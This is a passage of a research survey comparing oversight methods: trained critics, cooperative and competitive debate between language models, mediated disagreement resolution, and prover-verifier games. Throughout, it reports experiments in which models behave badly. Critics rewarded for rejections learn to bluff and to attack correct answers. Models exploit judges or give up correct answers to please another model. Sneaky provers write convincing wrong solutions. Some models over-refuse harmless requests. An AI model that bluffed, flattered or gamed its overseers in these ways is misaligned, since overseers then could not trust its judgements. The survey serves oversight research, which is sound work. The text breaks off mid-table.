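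One of the successful counterexamples was partly wrong. The problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula. A weak critique found that the formula matched several small cases, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique used the case of two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and said the answer should be 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula does fail in this case, but the correct answer is 5, so the critic won with a false calculation. In RLAC, the critic would have supplied only the input and the validator would have worked out the output, so the critic's mistake would not have mattered.

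A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped much more when the judge's scores were averaged across them than when only the most damaging critique counted. Averaging reduces the influence of any single misleading critique. An overseer could therefore get much of the benefit by sampling several critiques from an untrained critic, without rewarding any of them.

Training runs give more reason to keep updating the critic. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, an outside critic did no better than no critic. In Wu and colleagues' code experiment, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator adapted to it, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The effect on the generator was small. It scored 92.1% on HumanEval with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the updated one, a difference of two problems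 out of 164.

These findings are compatible with Arcadia Alignment's, because best-of-N selects among existing answers to one question at a time. A proposer in training can learn a trick that fools a fixed critic and reuse it on later questions, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect this.

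## Critics paid for accuracy or for improving the answer

The critics trained by Kenton and colleagues and by Wells and colleagues earned reward when the judge rejected an answer, and both learned to attack correct answers. An overseer can instead reward a critic for judging answers accurately or for helping the answerer improve them. Either reward gives the critic a reason not to attack a good answer, but the overseer needs a way to measure accuracy or improvement, which usually requires labels.

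### Two models rewarded for safe and useful answers

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to handle requests that are dangerous or only sound dangerous. A model can avoid every unsafe answer by refusing everything, so the 20,000 training prompts were half attacks, from a dataset called WildJailbreak, and half harmless requests that models tend to refuse, from OR-Bench. A game runs as follows:

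1. The conversation model answers the user.
2. The feedback model reasons in private and writes advice. It also flags the answer as unsafe, as an over-refusal (a refusal of a harmless request) or as neither.
3. If it flags neither problem, the answer stands. Otherwise, the conversation model reads the advice and writes a new answer.

The conversation model earns 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 for any other. The feedback model's reward is:

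0.65 × improvement × flags + 0.25 × flags + 0.10 × format

Improvement is the conversation model's reward for the new answer minus its reward for the first one, so it can be 1, 0 or −1. It is 0 if there is no new answer. Flags is 1 if the feedback model described the first answer correctly and 0 if not. Format is 1 if the output has the required form.

Training has two stages. At first only the feedback model learns, using the whole formula. Then both models learn, and the feedback model no longer receives the 0.25 term. By that point most first answers are acceptable, and Zhang and colleagues did not want the feedback model to adapt its flags to such one-sided data. With correct formatting, the formula gives these rewards:

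| First answer | Feedback model's action | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Flags the flaw, and the new answer is good | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Flawed | Flags the flaw, but the new answer is still flawed | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Flawed | Flags nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good | Flags nothing | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Good | Raises a false alarm | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A false alarm never earns a reward, which is the main advantage over a critic rewarded for rejecting answers. In the second stage, however, the reward doesn't penalize a false alarm, even if the advice ruins a good answer. The improvement is then −1, but it is multiplied by 0 because the flags are wrong. Only what the critic learned in the first stage and a small penalty for drifting from a reference model discourage false alarms. The feedback model intervened on 29.9% of OR-Bench test prompts before the second stage and 43.1% after it, while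 its flags stayed about as accurate. The conversation model had changed too, so the incentive may not explain the whole increase.

Zhang and colleagues call this a positive-sum game in which the same outcome rewards both models, but it is more exactly a partly cooperative one. Both models gain when the feedback model's advice repairs a flawed answer. If the first answer is already perfect, however, the conversation model gets its full reward and the feedback model gets almost nothing.

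The reward signal has two sources. WildGuard, a language model built for content moderation, labels whether an answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The prompt's source dataset determines whether the request was harmful. This method requires people to sort the prompts in advance but not to label individual answers.

Unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on the WildJailbreak test, and over-refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench. The averages below cover three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests.

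| System | Unsafe answers | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Untrained model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Conversation model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Conversation model trained alone, with a safety filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Untrained pair | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Untrained model given stock advice based on the correct flags | 7.0% | 16.6% |
| Trained pair | 3.7% | 7.6% |

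The conversation model trained alone is the best comparison because it learned from the same reward without a critic. Training it alone also produced most of the drop in over-refusals. The feedback model mainly improved safety, cutting unsafe answers from 12.2% to 3.7%. The results with stock advice show that the content of the feedback matters, since a model told only that it should not have refused often refuses again.

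The feedback model, unlike Kenton and colleagues' critic, stays in use after training, so its advice affects what users see. It rarely intervenes on ordinary requests, doing so on 6.7% of the prompts in AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction-following.

These results are weakened by the use of WildGuard to score the tests as well as the training answers. An answer that WildGuard wrongly accepts earns reward in training and counts as a success in testing, so judge hacking would not show up in the figures. Training also discourages the feedback model from correcting WildGuard's mistakes, because it loses reward when it flags an unsafe answer that WildGuard accepts.

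In one published example, a user asks for the advantages of downplaying environmental conservation, and the conversation model refuses. The feedback model suggests a neutral sentence about differing perspectives, and the new answer surveys those perspectives without really answering the question. It still meets both conditions for reward, because it is neither harmful nor a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues present cooperation as an alternative to zero-sum debate, but they did not train a version of their game with opposed rewards. They did compare two cooperative rewards. When they rewarded the feedback model for the new answer's score instead of the improvement in the score, unsafe answers rose from 3.7% to 8.4% and over-refusals fell slightly, to 6.7%. The flags also became less accurate when the improvement reward did not depend on them.

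### Helpful critics with poor judgement

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics for mathematics questions with known answers. An answerer with fixed weights writes a solution, the critic judges whether it is right and gives advice, and the answerer tries again. Earlier methods based the critic's reward only on the second attempt. For example, CTRL, the method introduced in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), did this for programming by running the revised code.

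Xi and colleagues tried three rewards of this kind:

- 1 if the second answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.
- The second answer's correctness minus the first's.
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a correct one, 0.2 for keeping a correct answer correct, and 0 otherwise.

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious. It protected correct answers but did not get much better at repairing wrong ones. The third reward made it too aggressive, so it repaired more wrong answers but did not learn to stop spoiling correct ones. In every case, the critic became better at recognising one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at recognising the other. Xi and colleagues report that training could also collapse.

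The first two rewards behave alike because, for a given first answer, they differ by a fixed amount and so rank all possible critiques of it in the same order. The choice between similar rewards may have mattered more in Zhang and colleagues' work because their algorithm compares rewards across different prompts.

An invented example shows why the third reward encourages too much criticism. Suppose the critic thinks an answer has an 80% chance of being correct. If the critic objects, the answerer will repair a wrong answer 30% of the time and spoil a correct one 10% of the time. If the critic approves, the answer stays the same.

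| Critic's choice | Chance that the final answer is correct | Expected third reward |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 80% | 0.160 |
| Object | 78% | 0.204 |

The third reward gives a critic five times as much for a repair as for leaving a correct answer intact, so objecting earns more here even though it makes the final answer less likely to be correct. Under the first reward, approving would earn more. But a critic that cannot tell which answers are wrong may then approve nearly everything, including answers it could have helped correct. Better judgement would solve both problems, though none of the three schemes rewards it directly.

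Xi and colleagues' remedy is to train the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward of 1 if it correctly says whether the first answer is right, and 0 otherwise. In the second, it also earns reward if the second answer is correct, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. The following results are for MATH, with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in both roles.

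| Critic | Final answers correct | First answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Trained only to imitate example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

With the 7-billion-parameter version, final accuracy rose from 45.7% without a critic to 58.4%, compared with 53.9% for CTRL.

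Much of the benefit seems to come from rewarding accurate judgement at all. The second stage alone does that, and adding the first stage improved the final answers by only one more percentage point. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a study of models that build websites, also gives some evidence that the order matters. Its critic did better when trained on the two goals in stages than when trained on both from the start.

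Both training stages in Xi and colleagues' method need an answer key. The critic does not need one after training, but its skill must then carry over to questions without labels, as with Hammond and Adam-Day's verifier. On datasets the critic had not trained on, the 7-billion-parameter answerer and critic improved accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7% on simple word problems, but only from 19.4% to 21.4% on harder questions that apply theorems from several fields. The small critic also helped a strong answerer less. When a 72-billion-parameter model answered 500 MATH problems, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.3%, although the critic correctly judged 89.2% of the first answers.

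These critics gave their critiques to an answerer already trained to use them. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained, which was rewarded for truth, instead had to persuade a fixed judge, and it learned slowly.

### Rewarding improvement without an answer key

An overseer without an answer key can use another model to measure how much a critic improves an answer. Xi and colleagues tested this on summaries of news articles, using a reward model (a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer) to score each summary. The average score was 19.7 without a critic, 19.9 with an untrained critic and 20.8 with a trained one. The same reward model also provided the training signal, so the increase could reflect better summaries or a better fit to that model's biases.

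A good revision is also weak evidence that the critique was good. A capable writer may improve a draft while ignoring useless advice, and a weak one may be unable to act on sound advice. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, changed the critic and the writer one at a time. Larger critics wrote critiques that looked better on their own but helped the same writer little on average. Larger writers gained much more from the same critiques.

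Kim and colleagues therefore have an AI judge read the task, draft, critique and revision together. The judge scores the critic from 1 to 10, based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the writer followed it and whether that part of the draft improved. Training alternates between the critic and the writer, and the writer learns to prefer revisions that rate above the original drafts in a comparison of quality. On WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, this raised the score of a writer with 8 billion parameters from 72.3 to 76.7. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way was also more useful than a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training.

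This reward assigns credit more carefully, but it makes some valuable criticism unprofitable. Suppose an argument in a research report has a fatal flaw and no available evidence can repair it. An overseer would want to know that above all, but a critic paid for improvement earns little by pointing it out. An easier, less important criticism that the writer can act on may earn more. The critic's incentives in such cases depend on the details of its reward:

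| Critic's reward | What the overseer needs | Reward for exposing a flaw nobody can repair | Reward for a false objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, as in Kenton and colleagues' game | A judge's votes | Yes, if the judge understands it | Yes, if the judge believes it |
| Zhang and colleagues' second stage | A safety classifier and prompts sorted by harmfulness | None beyond the format reward | None beyond the format reward |
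| Xi and colleagues' second stage | An answer key | Yes, for accurate judgement | None for judgement |
| Kim and colleagues' score | An AI judge that compares drafts and revisions | Little | Only if the judge mistakes it for a useful one |

Tying the critic's reward to the answerer's removes most of the critic's incentive to bluff, but it can also remove the incentive to report real flaws. A separate reward for accurate judgement restores the incentive to report flaws, and this part of the reward depends most directly on labels. If a model supplies the judgements instead, the critic learns to report the flaws that model can already detect.

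### A critic that is free to agree

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal did not train their critic, so they did not have to decide how to reward it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), a proposer writes an answer, and a critic prompted to evaluate it decides whether to agree. Both then argue their positions to a weaker judge. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require a model to infer a rule from coloured grids. The researchers needed the correct answers only to measure the judge's performance.

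The baseline was consultancy. The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that accepts every answer scores poorly. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge's checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
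| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two differences are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. A second consultant did not close the gap to debate on that pairing, so the critic's benefit did not come only from adding more text.

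Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge checks its claims rather than summarising them as testimony. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it classified answers no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking after the critic had spoken. In all five pairings, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary.

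It is also unclear how much the checking contributed. In the successful pairings, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's, which could happen if the judge trusted the critic as the better classifier. The researchers have since said that much of the judges' behaviour may be rubber-stamping.

The critic mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the rate of these errors fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. An untrained critic that was free to agree rarely invented objections, and it erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers. Wells and colleagues' trained critic erred instead by objecting to correct ones.

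Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply from the solver helped their weakened judge during training, but their critic had learned to bluff, so the solver had more to correct.

### Whether this is still debate

In an online discussion of the results, a reader who works on debate objected that the setup sounded like an elaborate grader, not adversarial debate. The reader argued that research on scalable oversight needs to test debaters who are truly opposed. The researchers agreed that their version was not adversarial. They plan to train models with reinforcement learning in both a zero-sum game and a mixed-reward game, but warned that this might be expensive.

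Their mixed game rewards one player and penalises the other when they disagree. When they agree, it penalises both if they are wrong and gives them nothing if they are right. The players would therefore share a reason to avoid agreeing on a mistake, unlike debaters who are only told to cooperate.

The researchers did not give the sizes of the rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for winning a disagreement and −1 for losing one or for agreeing on a wrong answer. If a critic objects and its chance of winning is q, its expected reward is 2q − 1.

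When the answer is correct, the critic gets 0 for agreeing, so it gains on average from a false objection only if the objection would succeed more than half the time. This removes the incentive for the small quibbles that Kenton and colleagues' critic learned, but a critic would still raise false objections if they usually succeeded.

For wrong answers, the result depends on who decides that both players are wrong. If the overseer has labels, the critic always loses 1 point by agreeing, so objecting is never worse. If the overseer relies on the judge, and the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers that nobody challenges, the critic loses only 0.1 points on average by agreeing. Objecting is then better only if the critic has more than a 45% chance of winning, so it would stay silent about a flaw that is hard to explain, as in Kovařík's example.

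## Debaters instructed to cooperate

Two research groups have studied cooperative debate more simply, by telling models to cooperate and comparing the results with debates in which each model tries to win. Both report that judges did better after cooperative debates. Neither group trained the models on a payoff, so the results show how existing models respond to instructions, not how they would behave after training on a shared reward.

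### Competing, agreeing and collaborating

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways for two models to debate whether a text contains an error. In competitive debate, one model argues that it does and the other that it doesn't, and each tries to persuade a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, the models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers until they agree. In collaborative debate, or ColMAD, each model still defends an assigned side, but it also looks for evidence the other has missed and accepts the other's valid points.

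The paper gives each version a utility, the quantity a debater would try to maximise. Y is the true answer, X₀ is the reasoning that both debaters wrote before the debate, M is the exchange so far, and mᵢ is debater i's next message.

| Version | Utility of debater i | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | P(judge chooses i's side, given X₀, M and mᵢ) | The chance of winning |
| Consensus-seeking | P(the debaters agree, given X₀ and M) | The chance of agreement |
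| Collaborative | I(Y; mᵢ given X₀ and M) | The new information in the message |

The competitive game is constant-sum because the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1. In consensus-seeking debate, the debaters share a payoff, but they earn it by agreeing, whether or not they are right.

The letter I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which a message reduces uncertainty about the true answer. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance of an error, and a debater's message points to the true answer 80% of the time. If the judge knows how reliable the debater is, the message carries 0.28 bits of information, out of the 1 bit needed to settle the question. Repeating an earlier point adds no information.

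This utility rewards information but not honesty. A debater that pointed to the wrong answer 80% of the time would also convey 0.28 bits, because a judge who knew this could believe the opposite of what it said. Chen and colleagues therefore ask for messages that are truthful as well as informative.

Using mutual information as a training reward would require ground-truth labels. In the example, a good message raises the judge's probability for the true answer from 50% to 80% and scores log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. A misleading message lowers it to 20% and scores −1.32 bits. The average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits, but only someone who knows the answer can tell which score a particular message should get.

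The formula is also ambiguous about how much the debaters share. Chen and colleagues set the two utilities equal, yet they write the utility in terms of each debater's own message. If each debater earned credit only for its own messages, the game would be partly cooperative, because both could do well but they would compete to mention a piece of evidence first.

### The argument that competition is cheap talk

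Chen and colleagues explain the weakness of competitive debate with the cheap-talk model that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. In a cheap-talk game, a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then acts. The message itself doesn't change either player's payoff, and the sender may want the receiver to act on a false belief. Such games have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the messages and the sender has no reason to prefer one message to another.

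Competitive debaters want to win whether or not they are right. Chen and colleagues conclude that an ideal judge will learn nothing new from these debaters' messages, so the judge's lowest possible error rate is the same with or without the debate. Real judges do not ignore the debate, and misleading arguments can make them do worse.

The comparison with collaboration is uneven because the theorem uses the equilibrium that is worst for the judge in competitive debate, but the best one in the other two versions. Babbling can also be an equilibrium when everyone wants the judge to be right, since a debater gains nothing by sending a useful message to a judge who ignores it. The collaborative utility avoids this because it counts the information in a message even if the judge ignores it.

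The proof also assumes the point in dispute. Its conclusion is that what debaters of unlimited ability say will be unrelated to the truth, because each will make the best possible case. That follows only if the best false case looks as good as the best true one, which Irving and colleagues denied in 2018. Competitive debates can be informative in practice, as they were for the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

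### How well the judges found errors

Chen and colleagues' main tests used ReaLMistake, a benchmark of answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 with errors marked by people. Those two models had been asked to write maths problems that meet a specification, check claims against evidence, and decide whether a question is answerable. The debaters were pairs of models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and the first debater's model also served as the judge. If the debaters agreed from the start, their answer stood without a debate.

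The main measure, F2, combines the share of real errors that the judge finds with the share of its reported errors that are real, with more weight on the first. Over ten random seeds, collaborative debate scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate, depending on the models, but only about 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than consensus-seeking debate. It also scored up to 4 points higher than single models.

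The paper's first version, from October 2025, reported a 19% improvement over competitive debate, while the latest version's abstract gives a gain of up to 10 points over earlier protocols in general. The 19% is probably an average gain in F1, a measure that gives equal weight to finding errors and avoiding false alarms, since F1 rose by an average of 18.7 points across eight pairings that checked GPT-4's answers. Neither headline figure shows how close consensus-seeking debate came in the ten-seed runs.

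F2 also favours a judge that flags too many answers as wrong. About 62% of GPT-4's answers contain an error, so a judge that called every answer wrong would score 89, higher than the 86 that GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 scored with collaborative debate.

The table shows how many answers each judge flagged, calculated from the published F1 and F2 scores. The results are from single runs on 140 maths problems, 87 of which contain an error. The judge's model is listed first in each pair.

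| Models | Debate | Flagged | Real errors found | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini | Competitive | 130 | 85 | 93 (66%) |
| Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini | Collaborative | 135 | 87 | 92 (66%) |
| QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 | Competitive | 57 | 47 | 90 (64%) |
| QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 | Collaborative | 99 | 82 | 118 (84%) |
| None, every answer flagged | – | 140 | 87 | 87 (62%) |

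With Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, the collaborative judge found every error by flagging almost everything, and it reached one fewer correct verdict than the competitive judge. The result for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length, is much better evidence for collaboration. There, the collaborative judge found 35 more errors and raised seven more false alarms. The debate also did better than either model alone, each of which reached 80% correct verdicts.

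That depended on having two different models. When GPT-4o mini debated a copy of itself and also served as judge, average F2 was 81 with collaboration and 61 with competition, but 82 for the model alone. With the weaker Mistral 7B as judge, collaboration scored 74 and competition 53. Collaboration beat competition with both judges, but an overseer would have done better using the model alone. This result is directly relevant to self-play, which usually pits copies of one model against each other.

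### Separating the instruction from the added checks

Under the collaborative prompt, debaters also quote their evidence, state how confident they are, and name one way their own argument could fail. A program checks that the quotations match the source, an idea from the competitive debates of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues tested these devices by removing them one after another, using Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini. Removing all three lowered average F2 only from 86.26 to 85.58. The devices raised the score for checking claims from 84.05 to 88.98 but lowered the score for answerability from 82.80 to 79.74.

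The cooperative prompt without the devices scored 85.58. The scores in this test match the runs with Llama 3.1 as judge, in which competitive debate scored 80.22, so the prompt gained 5.4 points over competition. The devices added another 0.7. Chen and colleagues compare the 85.58 with 57.34 for competitive debate, a difference of 28 points, but GPT-4o mini judged the debates that scored 57.34.

Chen and colleagues report a score of 75.40 for consensus-seeking debate with the same models, about 10 points below collaboration without the devices. The form of cooperation therefore seems to matter here, most of all on answerability, where consensus-seeking debate scored 60 and full collaboration scored 80. The gap was much smaller in the ten-seed runs, so its size is uncertain. Even the reduced prompt includes instructions to test both sides' claims and acknowledge the opponent's strongest point,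 as well as a request to cooperate.

### Looking for the crux

In Chen and colleagues' collaborative debates, each model still has a side to defend. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the models change sides. They borrow from mediation, where a third party helps people settle a dispute between themselves. The aim is to find the crux, the premise or step of reasoning that causes the disagreement. Disagreement Resolution works as follows:

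1. Two models answer a multiple-choice question independently. They continue only if their answers differ.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists the points of conflict and decides who has the stronger case on each.
3. Each keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for at most five turns.
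5. A weaker judge reads both final positions and chooses an answer. The judge can reject an answer that both models support.

One question asks for an intermediate step in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, from adding the two 3s, which is correct only if some route through 6 reaches 24 using all four numbers. In ordinary debate, the rules did not let GPT-4o concede, so it defended 6 for five rounds without finding such a route. The judge chose the right answer after both debate and Disagreement Resolution, but letting a model concede can save the judge from having to settle the dispute.

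Jiang and colleagues used 620 questions that exactly one of two models had initially answered correctly. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two broader expert-level benchmarks, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The judges were GPT-4o mini and the smaller Gemma 3 4B. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
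|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| First answer of the stronger model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 12.9 points overall and in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and benchmark. But debate was a weak baseline. After a debate, judges were right slightly less than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two answers. For GPT-4o and Claude, the judge also did better with two separate sets of arguments and no discussion than with a debate.

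Always accepting the stronger model's first answer would have been slightly more accurate overall than any of the methods, although Disagreement Resolution beat this for GLM and Kimi. An overseer would also need to know in advance which model was stronger. Jiang and colleagues also tested the methods without this shortcut, by selecting questions so that each model's first answer was right about half the time. Average accuracy was 59% with Disagreement Resolution and 42% with debate. The 59% is better evidence that discussion helped, because trusting either model alone would have given about 50%.

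### Agreement on the wrong answer

The two models often agreed on the wrong answer, even though one of them had started with the right one. GPT-4o and Claude did so on about 40% of the questions, and GLM and Kimi on 28% to 32%. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude ended up wrong on roughly 60% of the questions, which is less accurate than choosing at random between their two starting answers. These percentages are estimates for the runs with GPT-4o mini as judge, based on the published accuracies and the number of agreements.

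Whether discussion helps depends on whether a model is more likely to give way when it is wrong than when it is right. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed a right or wrong answer, which gives these rates per turn:

| Model | Changes its answer when right | Changes its answer when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
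| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o conceded almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so the judge could learn very little from its agreement. Kimi changed wrong answers much more readily than right ones, which helps explain why the second pair gained more from the discussion.

The models' stated confidence did not reliably indicate when they were wrong either. Jiang and colleagues converted "high" confidence to 0.75 and took the squared difference from 1 for a right answer and from 0 for a wrong one. A model that always reported high confidence would average 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM averaged about 0.07 and 0.54, so it was nearly as confident when wrong as when right.

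This also limits their main theorem, which states that Disagreement Resolution beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is accurate enough. The proof guarantees agreement on the truth with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the average squared difference for the less accurate model. With "high" set at 0.75, even models that were always right and highly confident would have a β of 0.0625, so the guaranteed probability would be only 0.5. The real models' mistakes raise β enough to eliminate the guarantee, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

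### How little the judge matters

Jiang and colleagues write the judge's accuracy as approximately:

accuracy = a × R + b × q × D

R is the share of questions on which both models end up right, and D is the share on which they still disagree. The judge accepts an agreed answer with probability a. After a disagreement, the judge chooses one of the two models' answers with probability b, and that choice is right with probability q. Questions on which both models end up wrong add almost nothing, because the judge seldom overrules an agreement.

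Suppose the models agree on the right answer to 60% of questions, agree on a wrong answer to 36%, and still disagree on 4%. The judge accepts 99.5% of agreed answers, always chooses one of the two answers after a disagreement, and picks the right one 60% of the time:

0.995 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.60 × 0.04 = 0.597 + 0.024 = 0.621

These inputs are invented but close to the measured values. If a better judge picked the right side 90% of the time, accuracy would rise only to 63.3%. In ordinary debate, where the models never agree, the same improvement would raise accuracy from 60% to 90%.

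When Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge for the GPT-4o and Claude discussions, Disagreement Resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judge on each benchmark, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger ones. The verdict in Disagreement Resolution hardly depends on the judge. GPT-4o mini, for example, accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the models agreed. This may be an advantage when the judge is very weak, but it also means the judge provides little independent oversight.

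### What happens without honest models or a right answer

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow the instructions and reason honestly. They suggest that a dishonest model would be a similar problem for debate and for Disagreement Resolution. However, their formula is a reason to think Disagreement Resolution is more exposed. A liar in a debate faces an opponent who keeps objecting until the end, whereas a liar in Disagreement Resolution only has to win over the other model, after which the judge hears no objection.

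They did test milder manipulation on GPQA. In some runs they told one model to flatter the other into agreement, and in others they selected the most persuasive of up to four arguments. Accuracy stayed between 67% and 71%, about the same as without these changes. This suggests the method can tolerate some flattery and rhetoric, but neither test included a model that deliberately promoted an answer it knew to be wrong.

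The analysis also covers only questions on which the models disagree and one of them is right. If two models answer 1,000 questions and give the same wrong answer to 100 of them, neither Disagreement Resolution nor collaborative debate would examine those 100, because both begin with a disagreement. The measured accuracy of 62.1% also excludes questions on which the models give different wrong answers, and an overseer without labels could not exclude those.

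Shared mistakes are more likely when the models are similar. Chen and colleagues calculated how many errors two models could avoid if a judge always sided with whichever was right. Errors would fall by more than 30% for some pairs from different companies, but only slightly for pairs from the same family. An overseer therefore has reason to use different models, even though copies of one model are more convenient to train.

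### Discussion and the loss of correct answers

Other experiments confirm that discussion can replace correct answers with wrong ones. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three models answer questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The models read one another's reasoning and revised their answers twice. The researchers compared the majority answer after these revisions with the majority answer before any discussion.

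Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 combinations of group and subject, including every group on the common-sense questions. The largest drop was on general knowledge, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%. Discussion helped in other cases, such as mathematics, where a group of one GPT-4o mini and two Llama models improved from 88.4% to 92.8%. Overall, when models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with it.

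*Debate or Vote* (2025) found that majority voting alone accounts for most of the improvement that researchers had credited to discussion among models. This matters for any cooperative protocol that ends in agreement, because agreement between two models is stronger evidence when they reached the answer independently than when one gave in to the other.

Wynn and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by telling each model that it would receive 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that it should maximise its total. The models gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Training the models on a reward for accuracy, rather than only describing one, might still work. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, the reward overrode the critic's instruction to be honest.

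Both papers on cooperative debate leave training to future work. Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding debaters for the information they provide. This would require labels, as cooperative rewards for training critics usually did. In Disagreement Resolution, an overseer could avoid labels by rewarding both models whenever the judge accepts their joint answer. But a judge like GPT-4o mini accepts almost any joint answer, so the models could earn nearly the full reward by agreeing as quickly as possible, regardless of which one was right.

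## Prover–verifier games with a helpful and a sneaky prover

When two cooperative debaters agree on a wrong answer, neither has a reason to object, and a weak judge will usually accept it. One kind of prover–verifier game adds an opponent and also trains the judge. A helpful prover writes correct solutions, a sneaky prover writes wrong solutions that look correct, and a weaker model called the verifier learns to tell them apart. Prover-estimator debate has a similar name, but its rewards are zero-sum and it has no sneaky role.

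### Who gains from each verdict

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, define the rewards. The verifier reads a problem and one solution, and gives the solution a score between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

−½ × error on the helpful prover's solution − ½ × error on the sneaky prover's solution

The verifier's error is 0 when it scores a correct solution 1 or a wrong solution 0, and it grows as the score moves away from the correct value. Each prover gets a higher reward for any solution that fits its role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) than for any that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, the reward is higher for those the verifier scores higher.

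The following rewards are a simple case that meets these conditions. The verifier gets 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A prover gets 1 if its solution fits its role and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the solution fits but the verifier rejects it, and −1 if the solution doesn't fit.

| Solution and verdict | Verifier | Helpful prover, if it wrote the solution | Sneaky prover, if it wrote the solution | Whose interests coincide |
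|---|---|---|---|---|
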